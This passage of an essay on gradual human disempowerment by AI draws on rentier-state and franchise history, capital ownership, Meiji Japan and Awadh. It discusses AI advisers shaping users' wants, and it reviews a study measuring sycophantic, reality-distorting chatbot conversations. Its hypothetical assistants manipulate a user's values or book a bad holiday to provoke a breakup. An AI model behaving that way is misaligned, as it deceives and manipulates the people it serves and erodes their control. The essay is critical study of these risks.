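An oil field employs few people, and a government that owns one can fund itself without taxing its citizens much. Political scientists call a state funded this way a rentier state. In early modern England and France, people demanded a say in government when kings tried to tax them, so a ruler who doesn't need taxes may face less of that demand. The ruler can also spend the oil money on jobs for supporters, or on police.

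Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. He compared countries after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each had been five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the idea, since farming needs many more workers and its income mostly goes to private owners.

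Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Statisticians can instead use "fixed effects" to compare each country with itself over time. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built their study around that remedy. They collected data going back to 1800 and used fixed effects for 163 countries. More oil was not associated with less democracy, and in their main test it was associated with slightly more. They also charted 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. As resource income rose, democracy scores tended to fall in eight countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

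In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980. Countries produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries the data cover. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

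With that change, and with fixed effects still included, oil had a clear antidemocratic effect in the later period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil democratized at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil democratized at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that the 53 charts have no control group. The oil states became a little more democratic, but other countries became much more so.

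This reply seems right about the timing, but Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and he and Andersen say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The effect is also fairly small, as they calculate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores after the mid-1980s. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross still concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

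Norway had an elected parliament from 1814 and had given nearly all adults the vote by 1913, before drillers found its first large oil field in 1969. Ross sees no antidemocratic effect of oil there, or in Britain or the United States. Other studies that he and Andersen cite suggest that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. The order of events therefore seems to matter. Norwegians already controlled their government when the oil money arrived, so they could decide how to use it. This is encouraging for people who have a working democracy before AI replaces them, but much less so for people who don't, such as those in China.

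Norway was a weak test, though. Its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and Norwegians still worked and paid income tax. Some countries can also do much worse than the average. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil, and then its democracy collapsed.

The Gulf monarchies complicate the claim in a different way. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but they have far fewer rights than the citizens, whose work the economy needs much less. An employer who needs workers can still hold all the power over each of them if he can replace anyone who complains and have them sent home. The citizens, meanwhile, mostly live well. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) warns that AI could turn governments into rentier states, and says that most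 people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a great deal of oil money on keeping citizens comfortable, though those citizens have no way to replace them.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

The history of the vote is one test of whether people get power when rulers need or fear them. In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers extended the vote mainly because they feared revolt. Suppose workers are close to revolt in a year when bread is expensive. The rich could promise to pay more tax and give more to the poor, but everyone knows they may break that promise once bread is cheap again and a revolt is harder to organise. Giving workers the vote makes the promise believable, because workers can then help to set taxes in later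 years too.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found support for this in Europe between 1820 and 1938, where governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries. Foreign revolutions make a good test because a country's own reforms are unlikely to have caused them. The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) also thinks that poorer men won the vote largely by threatening unrest. But he argues that women often won it because parties already competing for votes expected to gain from women's support. People can gain the vote in this second way even if they are neither dangerous nor useful at work, as long as politicians can lose elections.

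Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote was meant to outlast the threat of unrest that led elites to grant it. People who already have the vote might therefore keep it after AI has made strikes and riots harmless. But the theory gives elites little reason to preserve the vote if they find it expensive and no longer fear the consequences of taking it away.

Armies offer a partial test of whether people keep power when they are no longer needed. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made huge armies practical, and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and no great power still needs millions of infantrymen, but people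 in the democracies have kept the vote.

They did not keep everything. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the rich most heavily when mass warfare made it seem unfair for only the poor to sacrifice. The top rate of US income tax was 91% for most of the 1950s and is now 37%. Other causes, such as competition between countries for investment, could explain that fall. But the fall is at least consistent with people keeping a right that is hard to repeal while losing benefits that any new government can cut. Throughout this period, the same governments still needed their citizens to work and pay tax.

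Employers didn't always share the gains with workers, even when they needed them badly. Irwin and colleagues describe "Engels' pause", a period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain rose quickly but wages stagnated, because hand-weavers and others had too little bargaining power to claim a share. Koppl (2024), in *On Democracy and Capitalism*, argues instead that workers benefited from industrialisation immediately, and that Britain's greatest gains in political and economic liberty came only after they had become wealthier. If he is right, being needed made workers richer before it made them more powerful, but Irwin and colleagues' account implies that even becoming richer could take forty years.

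### When less of the income goes to workers

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that goes to people for working, as opposed to the part that goes to owners of land, machines and companies. If AI does most of the work, labour's share should fall, and with it the tax that governments can collect from workers. Irwin and colleagues give a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) for the most that a government could raise in this way, as a share of the economy:

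(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of income, a government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP by taxing them. That maximum falls to about 17% if workers receive 20% of income, and to less than 5% if they receive 5%.

A government in that position would have to tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption as long as people remain the main consumers. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, which a country could collect on use within its borders even if the company running the AI is abroad. They want governments to pass it early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early, though income from an AI tax would also free a government from needing its people's work.

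Irwin and colleagues warn that governments will run out of money, partly because AI companies move profits to low-tax countries. They also warn that governments will live off AI revenue and neglect their citizens. The same government can't easily do both at once. Which happens depends on who collects the profits, as it did with oil before and after nationalisation. The United States and China might be able to collect a lot. A country that rents its AI from American companies could lose its income tax revenue and get little in return, and its government might then want to help people but be unable to afford it.

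There is little sign of any of this in the data so far. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that job prospects had worsened for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, while experienced workers in those occupations were unaffected. This could be an early sign that AI is replacing workers, but it doesn't show that labour's share of the whole economy is falling. Irwin and colleagues call mass unemployment an open question.

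### Living on capital

People who lose their wages could still live on what they own. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that owning data centres and software should matter more than before if they can replace workers. This contradicts the common idea that money will stop mattering once AI can do everything.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people as a group would stay rich because somebody has to receive the income that AI produces. If AI systems earn no wages, all of that income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them as well as it could for anyone. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more copies of them until the wage barely covers the cost of computing, which would leave the AI systems little to save. Governments could also tax away more than half of what AI earned and give it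 to people. Duvenaud answers that some AI-run businesses would make a profit, reinvest it and build a lasting lead, as some companies do now. He also expects taxing machines to be about as hard as taxing corporations.

Davidson says that only a small fraction of people would own much of this capital. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of US households hold nearly nine-tenths of all shares. His argument is therefore mainly about whether *some* people keep economic power. Somebody would have to give most Americans capital before it applied to them.

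*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that Europe's aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and control of the political system, yet hardly mattered within a century or two. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats couldn't simply buy a share of every firm, because many of the fastest-growing ones were new and didn't need their money. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they mostly hold companies that are already large.

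Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that survived, and that revolutions and land reforms ruined many more. A family can also grow richer while its share of the country's wealth shrinks. Suppose landowners hold 60 of a country's 100 units of capital. If their land doubles in value to 120 while the country's capital grows to 2,000, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%. Their grandchildren can still live comfortably on that wealth, but it is too small a share to let them run the country.

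One reader thought that aligned AI would change the result. In this reader's view, aristocrats would probably have kept up if they had owned a given share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This applies Christiano's strategy-stealing argument to history, and it again depends on owners having AI as good as everyone else's and being able to invest where the growth is.

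Duvenaud wrote in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. He attributed this to consumer protection laws and to rules that discourage companies from listing their shares. Another participant answered that such rules exclude AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson thought the rules would concentrate wealth among the people who are allowed to invest, rather than move it to AI. When such a company lists its shares, ordinary investors can buy them, but earlier investors will already have received the gains from years of growth.

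Property also has to be safe. Kulveit argued that people in countries like Britain and the United States take property rights for granted, although these rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson replied that property rights already depend completely on the state, so he didn't see what would change. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses his savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on capital, the chance of losing everything might be no higher than today, but one successful theft or hostile law could leave people with no way to recover.

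Davidson's post includes a proposal to give more people capital without making them rely on a yearly payment from the state. A government would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Someone with $400,000 earning 5% would receive $20,000 a year indefinitely. A government can shrink a benefit just by not raising it with inflation, but it would have to act deliberately and very visibly to confiscate millions of people's savings.

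The plan would do less for people's influence, because a fund doesn't grow if its owners spend all the interest. If the economy grew by 3% a year, the fund's share of it would fall by more than half in thirty years, and at 10% a year it would fall to about a seventeenth. The owners would still have their income, but businesses and politicians would have less and less reason to care what the owners wanted. The plan also depends on the government being willing to keep the law, which is in doubt.

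### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit gives the British king as an example of an owner who lives comfortably but has no power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name. The critic who pointed to the execution of Charles I thinks that kings gave up power because they feared being executed. Kulveit and the critic may each be right about a different century.

Charles I's quarrel with Parliament was largely about money. He ruled without it from 1629 to 1640 on revenue he could raise himself, and recalled it only when he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament had power over him because he needed its taxes, though it took a civil war to settle how much power it had. This is much like the reasoning about oil states, since a king with oil revenue might never have recalled Parliament.

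The last stage of the British monarchy's loss of power was more peaceful. According to *Constitutional monarchy*, an encyclopedia article, Queen Victoria kept Lord Melbourne in office in 1839 against the will of Parliament. By the end of her reign, she could not stop William Gladstone, whom she found unacceptable, from becoming prime minister, although in 1886 she could still veto his choice of war secretary. Nobody threatened to execute her, but a critic could say that her predecessors' experience had made threats unnecessary.

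Another participant thinks medieval kings lasted because the nobles needed them to settle disputes, and that kings lost this justification once they tried to rule outright. A commentary in Mises Wire describes kings who sat in court and led armies in person. Judges, generals and ministers later took over this work, and kings became less necessary and lost power, as the claim would predict.

Ideas also played some part. One commenter on Davidson's post suggests that kings and aristocrats read authors who argued for giving power to the people, and were sometimes sincerely convinced. If AI writes most of what people read, it might likewise persuade them to give up power. But he points out that the French court tolerated Voltaire because hardly anyone else was as witty. AI could make every side's writing witty, so even a group with 1% of the resources might make its case about as engagingly as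 its opponents.

In 1920, Denmark's King Christian X used his formal authority to dismiss the elected government and appoint one led by his own lawyer. *Our would-be kings*, an opinion piece in The News, describes the public fury that forced him to accept he was only a symbolic head of state. Danish trade unions had threatened a general strike, so the threat that restrained the king came from people whose work the country needed. A public whose work was not needed would have had to find another way to put pressure on him.

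Britain and Denmark may also make losing power look more comfortable than it usually is. Bogdanor (1997), in *The Future of Constitutional Monarchy*, notes that five emperors and eight kings disappeared during the reign of George V, from 1910 to 1936. He attributes this mostly to military defeat and revolution, and much less to the spread of republican ideas. The monarchs who kept their palaces were allowed to by the people who had taken their power.

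In each of these cases, rulers stopped needing people for one thing but still needed them for others. Kuwait didn't need income tax but still needed soldiers and officials, and the United States ended its draft while employers still needed workers. Judging by these cases, people probably lose some power as rulers need them less, and those who already have votes and property probably lose it more slowly. We can't tell from them how much power people would keep if AI could do all of these jobs at once, because no government has been in that position.

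## When guidance by a more capable adviser becomes absorption

People who keep their votes and property could still lose control if AI shaped what they did with them. Suppose the council member with a loyal AI adviser takes office wanting to build houses, and talks to the adviser most days. Six years later she would rather spend the money on buses, and she votes for them, gets them and is pleased. She would vote the same way whether the adviser had taught her that the city had enough homes but people couldn't get to work from them, or had found that she was happier after conversations about buses and steered her towards them.

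The adviser's influence alone doesn't show that she has lost control, because teachers, friends and newspapers influence her too. Nor does she lose control just because she can't follow everything the adviser does. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded discussion, Christiano points out that most people already live among things they don't understand, such as an Amazon warehouse, and trust someone to run them in pursuit of goals they like. He doesn't think this is inherently bad. But her final vote doesn't prove that she is in control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with chatbots, similarly notes that users who make the final decision about whether to use AI-written material may still not control the action it carries out.

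### Wisdom and control

Byrnes, the safety researcher who cited Chávez as a leader who ignores advice, described a dilemma in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people lack wisdom, an AI that only satisfies their preferences will not supply it. He calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". For example, if the council member hates thinking about the city's debt, an adviser that follows her preferences may avoid the subject.

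A developer could instead build an adviser that gives more weight to the wishes she would endorse on reflection, such as leaving the city solvent. Byrnes thinks that would be good. But the wisdom would then come from the developer, who has decided which of her wishes count, and the adviser would be changing her by design. Many safety plans rely on people to correct an AI when it goes wrong, but this AI would be changing those people, so the developer would need to get it right the first time. Byrnes also doubts that people who are not yet wise would choose such an adviser. He argues both sides without settling the matter. On the more hopeful side, he suggests that it is an exaggeration to say people with such an AI are not in control.

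Christiano had earlier made an argument that would remove the dilemma. In a debate about a story in which automated companies use up the water and oxygen that people need, he asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. On this reasoning, if people end up dead or miserable when their AI could have warned them, the AI wasn't doing what they wanted. Likewise, an aligned adviser would bring up the debt, because the council member doesn't want the city to go bankrupt.

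Byrnes thinks a bad ending doesn't prove this, because people's preferences conflict. The council member wants a solvent city in ten years and a pleasant conversation tonight. If the adviser gives her a pleasant conversation every night until the city is bankrupt, it has still followed one of her preferences. The adviser can also affect which preference is stronger. She will want to talk about debt if it starts with the pensions that the city may be unable to pay, but not if it starts with the row that spending cuts would cause.

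Defenders of Christiano's view could reply that her wish for a solvent city is obviously the one that matters. Most people would agree, but "what she wants" then includes somebody's judgement about which of her wants should take priority. That judgement is easy here, but it would be much harder if she had to choose between her religion and a career, or if a city had to choose between growing and staying as it was.

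### People who want several things at once

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most alignment proposals neglect this difficulty. The proposals tend to treat the person or group an AI serves as having one consistent set of wants. In Kulveit and Hadshar's simple model, a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some procedure for turning what the parts want into action. A council fits the model well, with its members as the parts and a vote as the procedure. "What the council wants" could mean the result of the vote, what each member wants, or the best bargain the members could have struck.

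An AI can go wrong on any of these readings. Someone might ask an AI assistant to make her more productive at work. The assistant notices that friends, family and art take up her attention, so it does what she asked by making her care less about them. Another assistant might act on a person's underlying wishes instead of his request. When a man asks it for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner, it simulates years of his thoughts, concludes that he would really like to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

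Letting the parts bargain with each other has problems too. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about Pareto optimal arrangements, in which nobody could expect to do better without somebody else expecting to do worse. In such an arrangement, whoever predicts events better gains influence over time. Suppose two council members start with equal influence over an AI. Three events then happen, each of which one member had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4. The first member's aims now count (0.8 / 0.4)³ = 8 times as much as the second's. Both would have agreed to this in advance, because each expected their own predictions to be right.

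Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". It could also happen inside one person, with simpler wants gradually crowding out those that take more thought to work out. Kulveit later wrote that he doesn't trust the idea of leaving the problem to future AI systems. He added that existing systems already do a lot of this kind of interpretation, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

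### What people would want if they knew more

If people's present wants conflict, an AI could try to serve the wants they would have after learning more and thinking longer. The best-known version of this idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he wants the diamond.

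Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what all of humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a simple majority.

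Extrapolating like this gets less reliable the further it goes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, "spread" for how unpredictable it is, and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself. He suggests an AI should need much better grounds for doing something on people's behalf than for preventing something. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

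This would partly answer Byrnes, because the wisdom would come from the people themselves, as they would be after more thought, rather than from a developer's opinion of what is good for them. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, and to replace itself if the extrapolated people didn't want to live under it. He saw it as a way to ask humanity what should come next, and thought the answer might be something quite different.

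But the extrapolated versions of people would be in control. If the council member objects to a decision, the AI can reply that she would approve of it if she had thought longer. Her objection counts only if the AI predicts that her wiser self would share it, or would want her to have a veto. Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning when one person uses it to overrule another. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions, because an AI that obeyed a dangerous wish could kill the person who made it.

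Programmers would also have to choose the starting definition, and he hoped only that a decent one could improve itself. Kulveit and Hadshar think he was working on the right problem but that the idea is far from anything an engineer could build. It amounts to deliberately handing control to an AI that is guided by people's predicted wishes and need not follow their actual ones.

### Wants that adapt to what is on offer

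Philosophers studied a related problem long before AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, a want that changed to fit what was available without the fox noticing. Elster contrasts this with deliberately changing what one wants. For example, a runner who injures her knee and sets out to enjoy swimming knows she is changing what she wants.

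Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in an Indian village who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. Few people would conclude that the women had been fine before. But the programme deliberately changed what they wanted, which is the second half of Byrnes's dilemma. Most readers will still approve of it, so objecting to every deliberate change in people's wants would go too far.

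People absorbed into an order run by AI might, like the fox, stop wanting what they can't have. If no budget ever includes new houses, for example, residents may stop asking for them. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) predicts an end state called preference inversion, in which people experience their dependence on AI as something they prefer. Their independence would then be hard to restore politically, because few people would vote for it. This is a theory, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has reached the end state.

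Margondai and colleagues also take up the objection that people have always worried about new tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. The paper's reply is that AI can replace judgement, whereas writing replaced memory, and that no calculator was designed to keep people using it for as long as possible. Its main point is that a personalised AI builds up a picture of its user. An adviser with a record of six years of conversations can learn which arguments move the council member, which a book can't do. This difference disappears if the system stores nothing about its users, though companies are mostly moving towards more memory.

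Anyone can dismiss a want they dislike as adaptive, but the residents may simply prefer buses. So some philosophers look at how a want came about instead of what it is for. John Christman (1991) argued that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed, had she paid attention to it and thought about it clearly. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, adds that AI should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For example, an AI that protected everyone's values from outside influence in 1750 would have helped preserve widespread support for slavery.

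Manipulation is one illegitimate way to change someone's values, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Michael Klenk (2022) thinks it can be open, and that manipulators don't care whether their influence helps others to see good reasons. Klenk's account fits AI better, because an adviser trained to keep the council member talking may say whatever does so, whether or not it is true, without hiding or intending anything.

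### Four tests

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about someone whose wants have changed under an AI's guidance:

- Would her earlier self have agreed to the process?
- Does she know how the adviser is influencing her?
- Does she have other advisers who don't depend on the same AI?
- Can she still stop, at a cost she can bear?

The question is whether her earlier self would have agreed to the process, since someone who wanted houses would naturally have voted against ending up with buses. She might have agreed to six years of honest argument about the city's needs, but not to an adviser that tracked her mood and repeated whatever cheered her up. She could also drift in small steps, each giving the adviser a little more influence. Her self of a year earlier might agree to every step, though the woman who first took office would have been appalled by the result. So it helps to ask what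 she would have agreed to when she took office, as well as what she would have agreed to last year.

Knowing about an influence should weaken it if it works only by being hidden. If an adviser tells someone that it mentions road deaths first because that is what persuades her, and she still finds its case for buses convincing, the reasons are probably part of what convinces her. But knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it. Most adults, for example, know how advertising works and still buy the advertised products.

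Other advisers could tell her what the first one left out, but only if they are independent. Two chatbots built on the same model are closer to one adviser than to two, and even separate products may give similar advice. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that when a chatbot gives one seemingly complete answer, it steers people towards popular views without their knowing it and makes other views hard to find. Users who want to challenge an answer have to do most of the work themselves.

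The council member's ability to stop matters most, because it lets her correct her other mistakes, but it is also the hardest to observe. A person who has come to love the arrangement won't try to leave it, so we have to ask what would happen if she did. The council member might fail some of these tests and still be in control. Children, for example, don't agree to go to school, but they often leave with wider interests and more power to choose. But if she has nobody independent to ask and no way to stop, she couldn't find out that she had gone wrong, or do anything about it if she did.

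### Japan's teachers and Awadh's protectors

Two nineteenth-century governments took guidance from more powerful foreigners, with very different results. In 1868 the new Meiji government of Japan announced that it would seek knowledge throughout the world. It hired foreign experts, employing about 500 at the peak in the mid-1870s. Their contracts usually lasted a few years, and they had to train Japanese successors. The Scottish engineer Henry Dyer set up an engineering college in Tokyo in 1873. Tatsuno Kingo, one of its first architecture graduates, took over his English professor's post in the 1880s and later designed the Bank of Japan. By 1880 Japanese engineers had dug a railway tunnel through a mountain without foreign supervision, and by the end of the century few of the foreign experts were left.

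Japan's leaders do well on the tests. They chose the process and knew what they wanted from it. Several of them spent nearly two years touring America and Europe to see firsthand what they were copying. They hired British engineers for the railways, German doctors for the medical schools, and French and later German officers for the army, so no single country controlled the advice they got. They could end the arrangement by letting the advisers' contracts expire. But their wants still changed enormously. In the early 1860s some of them had wanted to drive foreigners out of Japan, and ten years later they were wearing Western suits.

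Ordinary people had much less say. The government conscripted peasants despite riots against conscription, and in 1877 it crushed a rebellion by samurai who had lost their pay and privileges. Western powers also limited Japan's tariffs by treaty until 1911. So the case shows a small ruling group, not a whole people, keeping control of its society's direction while learning from people who knew more.

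Awadh was a rich state in northern India, ruled by a nawab. In 1764 he lost a battle to the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. He then made a treaty with the Company and came to rely on its troops for his defence, at a price that kept rising. In 1801 the Company made a successor hand over about half his territory to pay for the troops, disband most of his own army and take the Company's advice on governing the rest. In 1819, with the Company's encouragement, the nawab took the title of king, the grandest formal authority a ruler of Awadh had held. The Company annexed the kingdom in 1856. The last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign it away but told his soldiers not to fight.

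The Company justified the annexation by saying that the kings had governed badly, which was at least partly true. But the Company's own help had contributed to that failure. Thomas Munro, one of its officers, had warned in 1817 that its protection made Indian rulers govern worse, because a prince with British troops behind him no longer had to fear his subjects. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states that stop needing their people.

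Awadh fails every test. The nawab agreed to the terms of 1801 under threat of force. An earlier treaty barred him from employing Europeans or dealing with foreign states without the Company's consent, which left him few independent advisers. His successors didn't always know which terms applied. When the Company's directors in London disallowed a treaty of 1837, the governor-general told the king only that he would not have to pay for some extra troops. Without a proper army, no king could end the arrangement. People can lose the ability to leave such an arrangement long before they stop wanting to. Many in Awadh had not come to like it, and in 1857 the former kingdom became a centre of the great revolt against the Company, which the British put down.

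Japan hired people to teach it skills, whereas Awadh never learned to defend itself without the people it hired. A city could follow Japan's example by asking AI to train its budget analysts rather than write its budgets, though the analysts would need enough real work to keep their skills.

Neither case closely matches AI. The Company was a rival that wanted Awadh's revenue. An aligned AI would not want to annex anyone, so relying on it might be much better. Still, from 1801 the Company could probably have taken the rest of Awadh whenever it liked, and little protected the kingdom except the Company's intentions. A society that depended completely on AI would be in the same position, even if the AI's intentions were good.

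Japan also had a strong financial reason to replace its foreign experts. The Englishman who ran the new mint earned more than the head of the government. By contrast, AI usually costs less than the people it replaces, so a finance office would save money by keeping it.

Most importantly, Japanese students could become as good as their teachers. Suppose students start ten years behind and cover two years' worth of progress each year. If their teachers' field advances by one year's worth each year, they catch up in ten years. If their teacher is instead an AI that advances by three years' worth each year, they will be 20 years behind after those ten years. People might still learn enough to ask good questions and spot some mistakes. But Japan's method was to stop needing its advisers, and that may not be possible with an adviser that improves faster than people can learn.

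### How people defer to chatbots now

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. Deferring to someone doesn't count in itself, and losing a skill counts only if she needed it to see the world accurately or act on her values.

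Researchers can rarely read a person's true values off one conversation, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. It looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make or carry out personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

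One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set that humans also rated, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

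They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and most of those who then acted on it kept believing it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude wrote and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements in this sample. They think all these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

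The AI seldom pushed its views on people who hadn't asked for them. Users typically asked whether they were right or what to say, took the answer and came back for more, and few argued. In conversations that distorted reality, the AI mostly agreed too readily with what users already believed, and less often made things up. This looks more like the first half of Byrnes's dilemma, in which an AI follows people's preferences and adds no wisdom, than the second.

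The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around June, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

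Users gave conversations flagged for potential disempowerment more thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values. Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Similarly, the council member's approval of her buses doesn't show how she came to want them.

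This matters because developers use people's preferences to train models. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training on such judgements may therefore not make the problem worse, but it probably won't solve it.

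Anthropic employees did much of this work on their own company's product, and two of the other authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The results may not hold for other chatbots. They also concern individuals, and even if many people are misled, that doesn't mean their society has lost its direction. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and what they produce reflects their values less well, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people value.

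Other research on how much people follow AI is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also describes Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI advice was more sycophantic than human advice and could make people less willing to act for the good of others. In a large British experiment on political issues, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

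In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic. Yet they made much the same donations in all three groups. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about years of them. The ratings also suggest that people can notice flattery and still trust the flatterer, so the test of whether someone knows how an adviser influences her may be too easy to pass.

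The effects of AI on its users can weaken with longer contact. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users made them feel better at first. This boost shrank with repeated conversations, and their wellbeing didn't improve.

Many users think AI gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day in early 2025. They often felt that AI had increased their ability to act, and this was an important reason they kept using it. Some had probably gained real abilities, but people whose wants had adapted to what the chatbot offered might say the same. One way to tell the two groups apart would be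 to see how they managed without it.

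## Why a delegated task is hard to take back

A person or a city finance office that has relied on AI for years may no longer be able to manage without it. A council that delegates its budget to AI keeps the right to take it back, but doing so takes money and effort, and can take more every year even if what people want stays the same. Within one organisation or country, it gets harder because people lose skills, staff leave, other systems come to depend on the AI, some people profit from it, and lawmakers write rules that assume its use.

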